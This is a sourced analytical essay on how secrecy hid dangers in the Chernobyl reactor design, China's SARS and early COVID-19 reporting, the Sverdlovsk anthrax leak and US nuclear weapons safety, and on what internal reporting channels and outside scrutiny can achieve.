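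Vladimir Dolgikh, the party secretary who oversaw energy, blamed the extreme secrecy of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, the designers' ministry. The premier, Nikolai Ryzhkov, complained that nobody let the state safety inspectors in anywhere, and wanted them to have an absolute right of access. But the problem went beyond access, as the regulator's representative admitted that the dangerous steam effect was already known when the design was approved, and that inspectors had never gone back to study the reactor's deficiencies. According to the Politburo's working notes (1986), Boris Shcherbina, the deputy premier who led the accident inquiry, added that the regulator took a narrow view of its job, looking only at the nuclear parts of a plant and leaving the rest to other inspectorates.

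Gorbachev said that everything had been kept secret from the Central Committee and that party officials had not dared to interfere. He claimed that with correct and timely information, the Committee could have acted and prevented the Chernobyl accident. Similarly, according to the Wilson Center, the KGB chairman's orders after the accident included a call for greater responsibility over local staff's failure to inform headquarters about problems at the plant.

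The 1979 file contradicts Gorbachev's first point, at least as a general statement, because it shows that the head of the KGB had sent the Central Committee a detailed warning about Chernobyl. Gorbachev's case is stronger on the reactor. The undated *List of Reports about the Chernobyl Atomic Energy Station* (1986), which covers papers to and from the Central Committee, has only two items from before the accident, Andropov's letter and Frolov's note. The list may be incomplete, but it fits what Andrei Gromyko, the long-serving foreign minister who was by then head of state, told the meeting, which was that nobody had raised these questions at the Politburo in the past.

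But information alone would probably not have prevented the accident. If somebody had sent the Central Committee the February 1984 letter about the rods, and the 1979 pattern had held, an official would have passed it to the designers' ministry. The designers would have replied that they knew about the problem and were dealing with it, as they had already written to the plants. Even in July 1986, after the accident, the ministry's deputy head, Alexander Meshkov, told Gorbachev that the country could keep running and building such reactors if staff followed the rules strictly, so he is unlikely to have been more worried in 1984.

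Even a complacent inquiry might have done some good, however. The designers had promised to limit how far operators could raise the rods but did not follow through, and a request from the Central Committee for a progress report might have reminded them. Shcherbina told the Politburo that there had been plenty of decisions on nuclear safety, but that officials had carried out far from all of them. Gorbachev's claim is therefore plausible if "information" includes someone who keeps asking, though weak if it means one accurate letter.

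Shcherbina's inquiry shows what the leadership could do once it took checking seriously. Ivan Yemelyanov, a deputy director of the design institute, blamed the explosion on a failed pump or a burst pipe, but investigators found all the pumps still in place. Experts working for the commission then judged the RBMK incompatible with modern safety requirements. By then the damage was public, and so large that no ministry could have dismissed the matter with a letter.

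The meeting's penalties gave officials little reason to be candid. Shasharin received a strict reprimand for the poor work of his ministry. Aleksandrov and the minister Yefim Slavsky were more powerful, and Gorbachev proposed only to draw their attention to their share of the blame. Officials also stayed cautious about telling outsiders. Savranskaya (2020), in *Top Secret Chernobyl*, points out that the Politburo knew by July 1986 that the design was at fault as well as the staff. Gorbachev said at the meeting that openness would be a great victory, but also that nobody should rush to publish what they had discussed. The first item on a KGB secrecy list from that summer, which Euromaidan Press (2021) published in part, is information revealing the true causes of the accident.

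### Why an alarm goes back to the accused

Shcherbytsky and Frolov both left it to the accused ministry to check the 1979 warning. They could have done so without being lazy or corrupt. Leaders who can't judge a technical claim ask people who understand the subject, and in a state-run industry those people mostly work for the body under suspicion. That body also holds the drawings and can order the repairs. Secrecy makes leaders more likely to rely on it, because fewer people elsewhere know enough to give a second opinion.

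A leader should ask the accused ministry for its side, but it is a mistake to treat the answer as if it came from an independent inspector. Suppose that, after a credible warning, a leader thinks there is a 50% chance that a building has a serious fault. The ministry and an independent inspector would each clear a sound building 95% of the time, but the ministry would clear a seriously faulty one 80% of the time and the inspector only 10%. An all-clear from the ministry should then lower the leader's estimate only to about 46% (0.40 / 0.875), while one from the inspector should lower it to about 10% (0.05 / 0.525). These figures are invented, but a leader who doesn't ask who did the checking will be equally confident in both all-clears.

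Sending a warning back to the ministry can also expose the person who raised it. At Chernobyl, dozens of workers had seen the bad concrete, and the KGB did not tell the ministry who its informants were. But if only five engineers know about a flaw, a ministry that receives a precise description of it can make a good guess at who reported it. An engineer who expects this may never send the leader a warning.

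## China's attempt to build a channel around local officials

A government that can't trust local officials can try to build a reporting channel that bypasses them, as China did for infectious disease after 2003. A doctor in any connected hospital could enter a patient's details electronically, and health officials in Beijing could read them within hours, without anyone in between having to approve the report. In December 2019 the system faced almost exactly the kind of outbreak its designers had in mind.

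### How officials hid SARS

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus disease, appeared in the southern province of Guangdong in November 2002. It eventually infected more than 5,300 people in mainland China and killed 349. Yanzhong Huang, who wrote the political analysis in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), thinks the health system did fairly well at first. Doctors noticed the unusual illness by mid-December, and provincial and health ministry experts investigated it in January.

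Their report of 27 January was marked "top secret", so only the most senior provincial health officials could open it, and none of them was available for three days. When the province finally sent a bulletin to its hospitals, most staff were away for the Chinese New Year. The marking also prevented Guangdong from discussing the illness with other provinces or with Hong Kong, which soon had an epidemic and passed the disease on to other countries. Doctors could not easily warn the public either, because every outbreak was a state secret until the ministry announced it. The report also did not mention that the disease was highly contagious, so reading it sooner would not have solved everything.

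Officials also hid information from the national leaders. The army ran 16 of Beijing's 175 hospitals and withheld their SARS figures from the health ministry until mid-April. The city government hid the scale of its outbreak from the party leadership because it feared disturbing the March session of the National People's Congress, the national legislature. On 2 April the premier, Wen Jiabao, chaired a meeting that declared SARS under effective control, based on the ministry's briefing.

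According to Feng (2023), in *Doctor who exposed the size of the 2003 SARS outbreak dies*, Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon at one of Beijing's military hospitals, and his colleagues heard a briefing about SARS in March and were told to keep quiet because of the congress. When the health minister told reporters that China was safe, Jiang wrote to two television stations and accused him of lying. Neither station used the letter, but *Time* magazine did on 9 April. Eight days later the Politburo's Standing Committee, its innermost group, warned officials against covering up cases, and on 20 April the minister and the mayor of Beijing lost their posts.

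Jiang was one of several causes. The World Health Organization (WHO) had already advised travellers to avoid Guangdong and Hong Kong, foreign newspapers were attacking the cover-up, and text messages had spread the news inside China. But Jiang had inside knowledge of the military hospitals, and his account got out because a foreign magazine could publish what Chinese television would not. The state kept him under surveillance until he died in 2023.

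### A direct line to Beijing

The law was part of the problem. *Beyond pilotitis* notes that a province needed the ministry's permission to announce an epidemic, and SARS was not on the list of diseases that local governments had to report.

The old reporting chain was also slow. Until the mid-1980s, counties mailed monthly totals to the city, which passed them to the province and then to the ministry. According to *Human Rabies in China, 1960-2014*, this took 30 to 40 days. Computers sped it up a little, but the figures still went through every level until the end of 2003. An office that wanted a smaller number could leave cases out of its total, much as the propaganda department in Pan and Chen's study left complaints out of its reports. Beijing had no individual records to check the total against.

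The new system, which started in early 2004, collects individual case records instead of totals. A doctor who identifies a listed disease must enter the patient's record within a legal time limit. County, city and provincial disease-control centres check the data, but the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) in Beijing can already see the record. Local officials can see it too, but Beijing doesn't rely on them to forward it.

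The central government paid 250 million yuan for the system and local governments paid 480 million, according to *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19*. By the end of 2006 it connected every disease-control centre, 95% of health institutions at county level and above, and 70% of rural health centres. Reporting became ten times faster, according to *Early Warning of Infectious Diseases in Hospitals*. By April 2014 coverage had reached 98% of the larger institutions and 94% of township ones. These figures measure how many institutions are connected and how fast a report travels once a doctor has entered a case, but not how many cases doctors left out.

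The system had some successes. During the 2013 H7N9 bird flu outbreak, hospitals had orders to file cases within two hours of confirmation. In November 2019, China CDC alerted the public to pneumonic plague in Inner Mongolia after only two cases. Yang Gonghuan, a former deputy director of China CDC who had helped set up the system, told the South China Morning Post, in *Coronavirus*, that it had done well with bird flu and plague, though both outbreaks were much smaller than Wuhan's.

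The designers had also prepared for unidentified diseases. A doctor whose patient did not respond to the usual treatment could report a case of "pneumonia of unknown etiology" (unknown cause). In July 2019 more than 8,200 officials took part in an online drill about a feverish traveller from abroad, and in October trainers were still teaching officials to investigate cases of unexplained pneumonia. Gao Fu, the head of China CDC, said publicly that there would never be another SARS incident.

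However, a direct line to Beijing is of little use if doctors and local disease-control centres ask their local superiors before using it. The political scientist Dali Yang (2026) explains in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* that local centres answered in practice to local governments, not to China CDC. Hospitals also answered to party bodies. According to a New York Times investigation that the NZ Herald republished in 2020, many hospitals had come to let local health officials decide about awkward infections before reporting them.

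### Wuhan, December 2019 to 20 January 2020

In mid-December Ai Fen, a senior doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, was treating a patient whose high fever did not respond to any medicine. By the end of the month doctors across Wuhan were calling the local disease-control centres about similar cases, many of them linked to the Huanan seafood market. One hospital had seven cases and two others had three each. Huang Chaolin, a senior doctor at the city's main hospital for infectious diseases, warned that the patients might be infectious and that it was unsafe to treat them in a general hospital.

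So the doctors did report the danger, but to local offices. By 30 December those offices had counted 25 cases, according to an internal document that later leaked. The rules required these cases to be entered in the national system, but nobody had entered them.

On 30 December the city health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices to request information about the pneumonia and tell them to avoid infections on their wards. Somebody, possibly a worried medical worker, put both online, where Gao Fu learned of the outbreak. "Everyone saw it on the internet," he told a reporter (The Japan Times, 2020). Late that night the National Health Commission, the successor to the health ministry, ordered experts to Wuhan. The next day Wuhan made its first public announcement and the government informed the WHO's Beijing office. Local officials have been vague about when and how they told Beijing,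 and China CDC has written only that it "learned of" the outbreak.

On 2 January national television reported that eight doctors had been punished for spreading rumours, which frightened others in the city. The next day some of the first cases finally entered the national system, and a district official told the doctor in charge of infection reports at Wuhan Central Hospital to report only after superiors had given notice. The city also began to count only patients who had been to the market or had close contact with someone who had. This rule excluded patients with no traceable link to the market, who were the best evidence that the disease was spreading through the city.

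China CDC registered no new cases from 5 to 17 January, although hundreds of patients were arriving at hospitals in Wuhan and elsewhere, according to internal bulletins described in the Associated Press' *China didn't warn public of likely pandemic for 6 key days* (2020). Hubei province, whose capital is Wuhan, was holding its two main political meetings of the year at the time. *Wuhan officials tried to cover up covid-19* reports that the city announced "zero" new cases every day from 11 January, which led most doctors to neglect precautions.

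The experts Beijing sent to Wuhan underestimated the outbreak. Xu Jianguo, who led the first team, said on 6 January that there was no chance of the disease spreading widely during the holiday. The second team, which arrived on 8 January, also found no clear sign that people were infecting one another. A later China CDC study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* showed that more than half a dozen doctors and nurses had caught the virus by then. The teams had looked for severe pneumonia in people who had visited the market, so they missed the milder cases and most of those with no link to the market. They were independent of Wuhan's government but relied on its officials for much of their information. Zeng Guang, an epidemiologist who visited on 9 January, remembered those officials as "very relaxed".

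On 12 January Yuen Kwok-yung, a microbiologist at the University of Hong Kong, confirmed the infection in six members of one family in Shenzhen, hundreds of miles from Wuhan. He said he informed disease-control centres at every level, including Beijing. The national figures did not include his patients until 19 January. On 13 January Thailand reported the first case outside China, and Beijing's leaders began to treat the outbreak as a possible pandemic.

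| Date | Inside the state | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January | Ma Xiaowei, head of the National Health Commission, tells provincial officials in a confidential teleconference to prepare for a pandemic | Officials point to the 41 known cases |
| 15 January | China CDC begins its highest level of emergency response and appoints Li Qun to lead a planning group | Li says on television that the risk of sustained spread between people is low |
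| 19 January | Experts including Yuen and Zhong Nanshan, who had helped identify SARS, tell senior officials that the situation is grim | Wuhan reports 17 new cases |
| 20 January | Beijing drops its public reassurance | Xi Jinping comments publicly for the first time, and Zhong says on television that the virus passes between people |

The memo of the teleconference records that Ma conveyed instructions from Xi, Premier Li Keqiang and Vice Premier Sun Chunlan, but not what the instructions were. Xi therefore knew something by 14 January, but nobody outside the leadership can say how much. He may also have received the Xinhua reporter's confidential warning by then through the internal reference bulletins, which were a separate source.

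It is also unclear who was responsible for the two weeks without cases. Associated Press reporters could not establish whether local officials had failed to report cases or national officials had failed to record them. Yuen's experience suggests that national officials failed at least once. Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, said he could release information only with authorisation from above. The Chinese government denies suppressing anything, and the peer-reviewed *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19* describes its response as organised and transparent. That description is hard to reconcile with what Ma and Li said in the same week.

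### Failed, overridden or late

Some doctors said they did not know how to report a disease that was not on the standard list. An inadequate system may therefore explain some of the hesitation in mid-December, when each hospital had only a few puzzling patients. It doesn't explain what happened at the end of the month, when officials had already counted 25 cases and the system had a category for them.

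The evidence fits better with local officials overriding a system that could have worked. They collected the cases, kept them out of the national database and told at least one hospital to wait for permission. Dali Yang told the New York Times that the local health administration had clearly chosen not to use the system. In his 2026 paper, Yang compares the system to the Maginot Line, the French border fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. The officials may not have known how serious the outbreak was. Shao Yiming, a virologist at China CDC, thought Wuhan's leaders expected it to die out as bird flu had. A reporting system has to work when local officials are too optimistic as well as when they deliberately conceal a problem.

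Others put more weight on the six days after 14 January, when national leaders knew enough to prepare hospitals but did not warn the public. Daniel Mattingly, who studies Chinese politics at Yale, guessed that they wanted calm before the big political meetings in March. Ray Yip, a former head of the American disease-control agency's office in China, thought the delay reasonable because the government was already doing the right things in private. Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist in Hong Kong, pointed out that health officials can lose credibility if they raise the alarm too early. This is a fair defence of the six days, but the leaders had already taken two weeks to be persuaded, and the Thai case persuaded them rather than the direct line. Swaine (2020) judges that the central authorities generally followed their emergency procedures, with the early reporting as the major exception.

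Both delays led to many more infections. One study estimated that acting a week earlier would have cut infections by two-thirds, and another that acting three weeks earlier would have prevented 95% of cases. The two figures are consistent if each week of delay roughly tripled the total, because acting three weeks earlier would then have left about 4% of cases. At that rate, the two weeks before 14 January multiplied the eventual number of cases by about nine, and the six days after it by about two and a half. The estimates hold only if the government would have acted as forcefully on much weaker evidence.

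Several open countries also responded badly. The United States had nearly two months to prepare after 20 January. According to the Associated Press, President Trump ignored warnings from his own staff, and the government sent out flawed test kits. Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, called for a strategy of "herd immunity", and Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, dismissed the disease as a little cold. These leaders had public warnings and still acted slowly, so we can't assume that an open China would have locked down Wuhan in the first week of January. But they failed at the last of the five steps, after the outbreak was widely known. None of these countries was the first to face the virus, so we can't tell from their record how quickly an open country would have recognised it.

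### The second redesign

China has since rebuilt the system again. A revised infectious-disease law, in force since September 2025, lets the authorities use their strictest measures against a disease before they know its cause. A second law, in force since November 2025, protects people who report outbreaks, and in February 2026 the government announced rewards for those who are first to report a major outbreak. The protection and rewards address the reporting condition by making it less risky to speak and giving people another reason to do so.

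New rules also require officials to monitor fever clinic visits, online medicine sales and reports the public makes to telephone hotlines. Clinic visits and drug sales are useful because nobody has to volunteer the information. A mayor can pressure a hospital director, but he will find it much harder to stop large numbers of people from buying medicine.

Yang thinks China will probably handle the next outbreak better, especially once the leaders decide it is serious. He is less confident about the first uncertain days, because local officials still have reasons to avoid blame and the disease-control administration must still uphold the party's leadership. Huang warned in 2004, when the direct line was new, that without political change the same pattern of cover-up and inaction was likely to recur.

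### From a disease to a secret machine

Some of this applies to any secret program. A leader who sets up a direct line for engineers should include a category for unexplained faults, as the Chinese designers did, and should protect anyone who uses the line from their own director. He should also let visiting experts choose which records to see, since Beijing's teams mostly saw the cases that met Wuhan's criteria.

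But the outbreak was an easier test than a secret technology would be. Doctors in several hospitals saw the same illness within weeks and had no part in causing it, whereas an engineer who reports a flaw may have helped design it. The patients also travelled, and the news that corrected what Beijing believed came from people outside Wuhan's control: whoever leaked the notices, a Hong Kong microbiologist and Thai health authorities. A faulty reactor or weapon stays in one guarded place, so foreign governments may learn of the fault only after an accident.

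When only a few engineers know of a flaw, informants seldom hear of it, and it is also less likely to leak. Suppose each person who knows about a danger has a one in fifty chance of making it public. If 200 hospital workers know, the chance of a leak is about 98%, but if five engineers know, it is about 10%. The engineers might be braver than the hospital workers, but they would also face heavier penalties and be easier to identify.

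A secret program could copy the monitoring of fever clinics and drug sales by having its machines automatically send their operating records to an office outside the program. That would help with dangers that leave a recognisable trace. Health officials already know that a rise in fevers may mean an epidemic, but with a new technology somebody has to work out which readings are warning signs, and at first only the people who built it may be able to do so.

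## What outside scrutiny adds, and how it also fails

Outsiders often correct a government by accident, while doing their own work. The Thai doctors whose report changed minds in Beijing were treating a sick traveller, not checking on Wuhan.

Outsiders can do four things for a leader that his own staff do badly. They raise the chance that somebody exposes a concealed danger (q in the official's calculation). Their judgement is more reliable because their careers don't depend on the answer. Some of them know things that nobody on his staff knows. They can also make the leader himself face consequences for doing nothing, which hardly any internal channel can do, because he can always file a confidential report and forget it.

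### Fallout over Sweden

On the morning of 28 April 1986, two days after the Chernobyl explosion, a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant north of Stockholm. The managers suspected a leak at the plant and sent most of the staff home. Then other places in Sweden also reported higher radiation. The mixture of radioactive elements pointed to a reactor, and the wind had been blowing from the Soviet Union. Soviet officials told Swedish diplomats that they knew of no accident. That evening, Moscow television broadcast a statement of a few sentences acknowledging one.

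According to Savranskaya's collection of documents, radioactive dust travelled 900 miles in about a day, and Swedish experts worked out almost everything that mattered within two days of the explosion. A heavily censored CIA memo in the collection shows that the agency learned of the accident on 28 April, first from Sweden and then from the Soviet announcement. The CIA had spy satellites and a large budget for watching Soviet nuclear sites, but the first news came from people measuring radiation for their own safety.

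Soviet leaders learned nothing new from the Swedish measurements. The authorities had already emptied Pripyat on the afternoon of 27 April, but people in Kiev, in Belarus and in the rest of Europe had heard nothing. *Political Fallout* (2017), a study of the emergency response, finds that the civil defence organisation urged prompt measures to inform the population and move people out of danger, while the Communist Party and the KGB had other fears. An internal body had therefore given the right advice and been overruled. The Swedish measurements made silence pointless, but they settled only part of the internal argument. Kiev still held its May Day parade, and Gorbachev did not speak about the accident on television until 14 May.

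Sweden could do this because fallout crosses borders, but the contamination from an earlier Soviet accident stayed almost entirely inside the country. In September 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at a secret plutonium plant in the Urals. Within a few years the CIA had reports of a serious accident there, which it kept to itself. The exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev mentioned the disaster in *New Scientist* in 1976, assuming that Western experts knew about it, but some of them dismissed it as nonsense. He then reconstructed it from Soviet research papers on contaminated lakes, plants and animals, which falsely described the contamination as an experiment and left out the location. *The Soviet Nuclear Power Industry*, a 1981 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, still referred to "alleged" accidents. Moscow admitted the explosion in 1989.

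A foreign government that knows of a danger doesn't necessarily provide outside scrutiny. The CIA answered to a president and had its own secrets to protect, so it was no more help to people living in the Urals than the KGB was.

### The reactor designer's complaint

Nikolai Dollezhal was the RBMK's chief designer and headed the institute that in 1984 sent the plants its calm letter about the shutdown rods. In 1979, aged 79, he also became the best-known public critic of Soviet nuclear power when he and the economist Yuri Koryakin published their doubts in *Kommunist*, the Central Committee's journal.

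As Nahaylo (1986) summarises it in *Leaking the Nuclear News*, this article argued that nuclear plants took up too much land and water, that waste was hard to store, and that radiation might escape while fuel was being moved. The two men wanted new plants built away from densely populated areas. People sometimes cite the article as an ignored warning about Chernobyl's reactor, which is a mistake, as the summary doesn't mention control rods, steam or the RBMK. Dollezhal had already written about the ecological problems of nuclear power in a technical journal in 1977, according to the footnotes of *Esoteric Policy Debate* (1985), a study of how Soviet and East German specialists discussed nuclear safety. In *Kommunist* he was taking that argument to the party.

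It was still a bold thing to print. In 1971 A. M. Petrosyants, the head of the state atomic energy committee, had stated the official position that nuclear plants were as safe as any other industrial plant and could be located in densely populated areas, even inside large cities. Ten years later, the Office of Technology Assessment found no sign that this position had changed. Planners meant to raise nuclear power's share of electrical capacity from about 5% in 1980 to 14% in 1985. They also meant to build nuclear heating plants in cities, because long pipes lose heat.

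According to Chernyaev's notes of the July 1986 Politburo meeting, Gorbachev said that "they gagged" Dollezhal and that officials had humiliated him at a press conference in front of foreign journalists. Dolgikh, the party secretary for energy, agreed that Dollezhal had been raising the alarm and that people had called him incompetent. The attack didn't completely suppress his argument. A reading list by Pilat, an analyst at the US Congressional Research Service, includes a January 1980 article by Dollezhal and Koryakin in the American *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

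At the same meeting Boris Shcherbina, who led the accident inquiry, named Dollezhal among the designers who had not ensured that the RBMK was safe and had not examined its reliability critically. Gorbachev's praise and Shcherbina's charge can both be fair. Dollezhal was close to an independent expert on where to build power stations, because he would lose little if planners chose less populated sites, but on the reactor he was judging his own life's work. An expert's independence can vary from one question to the next, so a leader who wants an independent opinion has to check it for each question.

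Chernobyl's first reactor had been running for two years when the article came out, so listening to him could not have changed the plant's location. It might have stopped the ministry from adding more reactors there, including the one that exploded.

The press could sometimes criticise a particular plant, which Dollezhal had not done. On 27 March 1986, a month before the explosion, the journalist Kovalevska wrote about the building of Chernobyl's fifth reactor in the Ukrainian writers' newspaper *Literaturna Ukraina*. She described defective materials, interrupted supplies, bad organisation and demoralised workers, and wrote that problems from the first reactor had multiplied in the later ones. Nahaylo thinks she was testing how much the censors would allow.

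Kovalevska had found the same kind of fault as the KGB's informants, and like them she missed the problem with the rods. She was free to speak, up to a point, but she couldn't report a danger her sources didn't know about.

### What the experts in Vienna accepted

The international experts who met in Vienna in August 1986 had the knowledge that Kovalevska lacked. The International Atomic Energy Agency had invited the Soviet Union to explain the accident to them.

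At the July Politburo meeting the power minister, Majorets, had pointed out that foreigners had evidently already modelled the accident from published information, and asked whether Moscow should now "present lies to the IAEA". Gorbachev wanted to give the world as much information as possible, partly because the West knew the facts anyway. The prospect of foreign questions was already doing some good, whereas after the Leningrad accident in 1975 no Soviet minister had needed to worry about what foreigners would say.

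Valery Legasov, a deputy director of the Kurchatov Institute, led the delegation. He had told the Politburo that the reactor did not meet safety requirements. In Vienna, he and his colleagues spoke far more openly than expected, describing the steam effect and giving figures for the reactor's condition before the explosion. But they blamed the accident on an unlikely series of violations by the operators and left out the role of the control rods.

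The IAEA's safety advisers wrote in 1992 that they had found this account plausible and had not tried to work out alternatives, although they knew other explanations were possible. They had no documents to check what the operators had supposedly done wrong. Their September 1986 report stated that safety procedures forbade running the reactor for long below 700 megawatts. No such rule existed, and the claim came from oral statements by Soviet experts in the week after the meeting. The report also treated disabling the emergency cooling system as a violation, although the chief engineer had authorised it. It claimed that one automatic shutdown, which the operators had blocked, would have saved the reactor. By 1992 the advisers thought this shutdown might well have destroyed it a little sooner.

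These mistakes mattered to the plant's staff. In 1987 a Soviet court sentenced the director and the deputy chief engineer to ten years in a labour camp. At the time, the most authoritative foreign report put nearly all the blame on the staff.

In fairness to the advisers, they warned in the 1986 report that it would be surprising if everything in it turned out to be correct, given how little time they'd had. They were also studying a complicated event through a computer model that the Soviet side had adjusted to fit sparse and inaccurate plant data. But they did not say in the report that the whole case against the operators depended on claims from the industry that had built the reactor, and most readers would not have guessed it.

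The error did not last, because analysts abroad used the figures the delegation had left behind to work out the rods' part in the explosion. Soviet experts acknowledged the rod effect at another Vienna conference in 1987. Outsiders thus took about a year to expose a secret that the industry had kept since 1983. Revising the official account took five more years and required help from insiders. The advisers relied on two Soviet commissions. Steinberg, who led one, told Nuclear Engineering International that institutes under the designers' own ministry had run calculations at his request and actively helped him.

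Even then the advisers did not withdraw their first report. They shifted much of the blame to the design and the regulators but still held that the operators had shown very poor judgement. Critics have disputed the revised account too. An article in Nuclear Engineering International rejects the advisers' claim that water was boiling near the bottom of the core before the accident. By its calculation, boiling at that power began at the very top, seven metres higher.

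The foreign experts told the designers nothing they didn't already know. Their knowledge was useful mainly to everybody else, who could now ask why nobody had fixed the rods. The Soviet industry did once learn something from outside, though too late for Chernobyl. Scientists quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Moscow Rated Damaged Plant Among Safest* said that the accident at Three Mile Island had persuaded Soviet planners to put new plants inside heavy steel and concrete shells like those around American reactors.

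### The tainted meat of Sverdlovsk

The Vienna experts were wrong about the rods for about a year. Some careful, honest Western scientists accepted a false account of another Soviet accident for much longer.

In April 1979 people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, a city of more than a million in the Urals, began dying of anthrax, a bacterial disease that usually comes from infected animals. At least 66 died within weeks. An army laboratory that worked on biological weapons was in the same part of the city. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such weapons, and the treaty had been in force since 1975, so an accident at the laboratory would have proved that the country was violating it.

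Émigré newspapers carried rumours of the outbreak within months, and in March 1980 the American government publicly asked for an explanation. The Soviet government answered that people had eaten meat from infected cattle, some of it sold illegally. This was plausible, because anthrax was known among livestock in the region and infected meat can give people an intestinal form of the disease.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons, advised the CIA on the question in 1980 and thought the evidence did not settle it. In 1986 he discussed the outbreak with Soviet doctors in Moscow. In 1988 several of them travelled to the United States, where they described the cases to American scientists and showed them autopsy photographs. Meselson and others found their account plausible. American intelligence officials still suspected the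 laboratory, but they could not publish most of their evidence, and some early reports had greatly exaggerated the number of deaths.

Russian journalists began questioning the story in 1990 and 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing. In May 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been Sverdlovsk's party chief at the time of the outbreak, said that the military had caused it. Meselson took a team to the city that June. The KGB had removed the hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples and notes. In 1993 they and two colleagues described 42 cases with damage in the chest, as happens when people inhale the spores. Meselson's team plotted where the victims had been in the daytime on Monday 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip running about four kilometres from the laboratory to the edge of the city, in line with that day's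 wind. Animals had died farther along the same line, in villages up to 50 kilometres away. The team published its findings in *Science* in November 1994, fifteen years after the leak.

Meselson was independent, since nothing in his career depended on the Soviet army. The problem was that he was judging evidence the accused party had chosen. In the earlier example, an independent inspector who cleared only 10% of faulty buildings could bring a leader's estimate of a serious fault down from 50% to about 10%. Suppose that he sees the true file only one time in four. Otherwise the builders show him a file with the fault removed, and he clears the building 95% of the time, as he would any sound one. He will then clear a faulty building about 74% of the time (0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.95), and an all-clear will bring the estimate down only to about 44%. An all-clear from the builders' own ministry,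 which made little effort to find faults, brought it down to 46%.

An honest scientist in this position can do harm, because the public trusts him more than it trusts the ministry. By 1988 some of the best-informed people in the field supported the Soviet account, which made it harder for others to press for an inspection.

| Danger | Insiders knew | Public learned | What outsiders could examine themselves |
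|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl's fallout | 26 April 1986 | 28 April 1986 | The air over Sweden |
| Chernobyl's shutdown rods | 1983 | 1986–87 | Figures released in Vienna |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax leak | 1979 | 1992 | Almost nothing until they visited |
| Urals waste explosion | 1957 | 1976–89 | Research papers with the location left out |

Outsiders learned of accidents faster when they had their own measurements than when they had to ask for evidence. But in every row, the foreigners found out after the harm had happened, which is too late by the five-step test. A better test of outside scrutiny would be a case where outside critics of a secret program got a fault repaired before it killed anybody.

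### A warning about American bombs

The long dispute over the safety of American nuclear weapons comes close to such a case. It also helps separate the effects of secrecy from those of dictatorship, because the United States had a free press and elections throughout but kept its weapons about as secret as anything in the Soviet Union.

Sandia National Laboratories, in New Mexico, designs the switches, fuses and other non-nuclear parts of American weapons. After bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, the government set a new standard that the chance of a weapon causing a nuclear explosion in an accident, such as a fire or crash, should be no more than one in a million. Sandia's engineers burned and crushed parts of older weapons to see whether they met it. They found that circuit boards stop insulating when they char, so a fire could let electricity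 bypass the safety switches along a path nobody could predict.

Their solution was to put the parts that set off the weapon inside a sealed barrier. A "strong link" in the barrier stayed locked unless it received a particular electrical pattern that no accident was likely to produce. A "weak link", such as a component that fails at a fairly low temperature, would break in a fire before the strong link failed, leaving the weapon inoperable. New weapons began to include this system in 1977.

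Thousands of older weapons did not. In November 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for the weapons, that the laboratory could no longer vouch for the safety of several types carried on aircraft. He recommended that the military fly them only when national security absolutely required it, until they were refitted or retired. Robert Peurifoy, the engineer behind the letter, pressed the point for the next sixteen years.

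Sandia's engineers faced obstacles similar to those at Chernobyl. The laboratory could advise, but the military owned the bombs and decided how to use them. Refitting old weapons cost money that the Air Force preferred to spend on new ones. No accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion, and officials took this as proof that the risk was small. According to the journalist Eric Schlosser, who reconstructed the dispute from interviews and declassified papers, the engineers began showing visiting officials a charred circuit board, but most of the officials left without acting.

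In September 1980 a B-52 bomber loaded with nuclear weapons caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and burned for hours while a strong wind blew the flames away from the weapons. A few days later a Titan II missile exploded in its silo in Arkansas and threw out its warhead, without a nuclear explosion. In 1988 the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory told senators in a closed session that a change in the wind at Grand Forks could have spread plutonium over a large area. Bombers carrying the same type of missile as the Grand Forks plane continued to stand at the ends of runways.

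That changed in 1990. In May the *Washington Post* reported concerns that a fire might set off this missile, the SRAM. In June Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, ordered the missiles off the bombers on alert. The House Armed Services Committee appointed a panel of three physicists with access to the secret files. They were Sidney Drell of Stanford, who had no stake in the weapons programs; Charles Townes, a Nobel prizewinner; and John Foster, a former director of Livermore. Their unclassified report in December largely agreed with what Sandia had been saying since the 1970s. In September 1991 President Bush took the bombers off alert and retired the missile.

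Sandia's warning had passed the first three of the five steps by 1974. The last two, independent confirmation and action, took another sixteen years, longer than the ten years between the Leningrad commission's doubts about the RBMK and the Chernobyl explosion. On this evidence, a free country does not repair a secret weapon any faster than a dictatorship repairs a reactor. In both cases, the owner judged whether the weapon or reactor was safe enough, and few outsiders knew its safety was in question.

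The regime mattered in other ways. Peurifoy kept raising objections for sixteen years and still retired as a Sandia vice president. Congress could appoint its own experts without asking the Air Force. A newspaper could print the story, and once one had, in May 1990, Cheney would have been answerable for any fire that followed because the public knew he had been warned.

I don't think the newspaper deserves all the credit. The Berlin Wall had fallen the previous November, and missiles on alert were becoming much easier to give up. The panel had also criticised the W88, a warhead for the Navy's Trident submarines, because it uses a sensitive type of explosive close to the missile's fuel. The Navy wanted that weapon, and it is still in service. Publicity and good experts succeeded in the case where the military's reasons for resisting had grown weak.

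### What openness costs

Program managers may want secrecy because publication can start a race, not only to hide their mistakes. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in America, Britain and France not to publish experiments on the neutrons that uranium gives off when it splits, because they showed whether a chain reaction was possible. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published its results anyway, in March and April. Within days of the April paper, German scientists were writing to their government about nuclear explosives and nuclear power, and a German uranium project started that spring. Such work might have begun soon anyway, since many physicists had seen the possibility, but the paper clearly sped it up.

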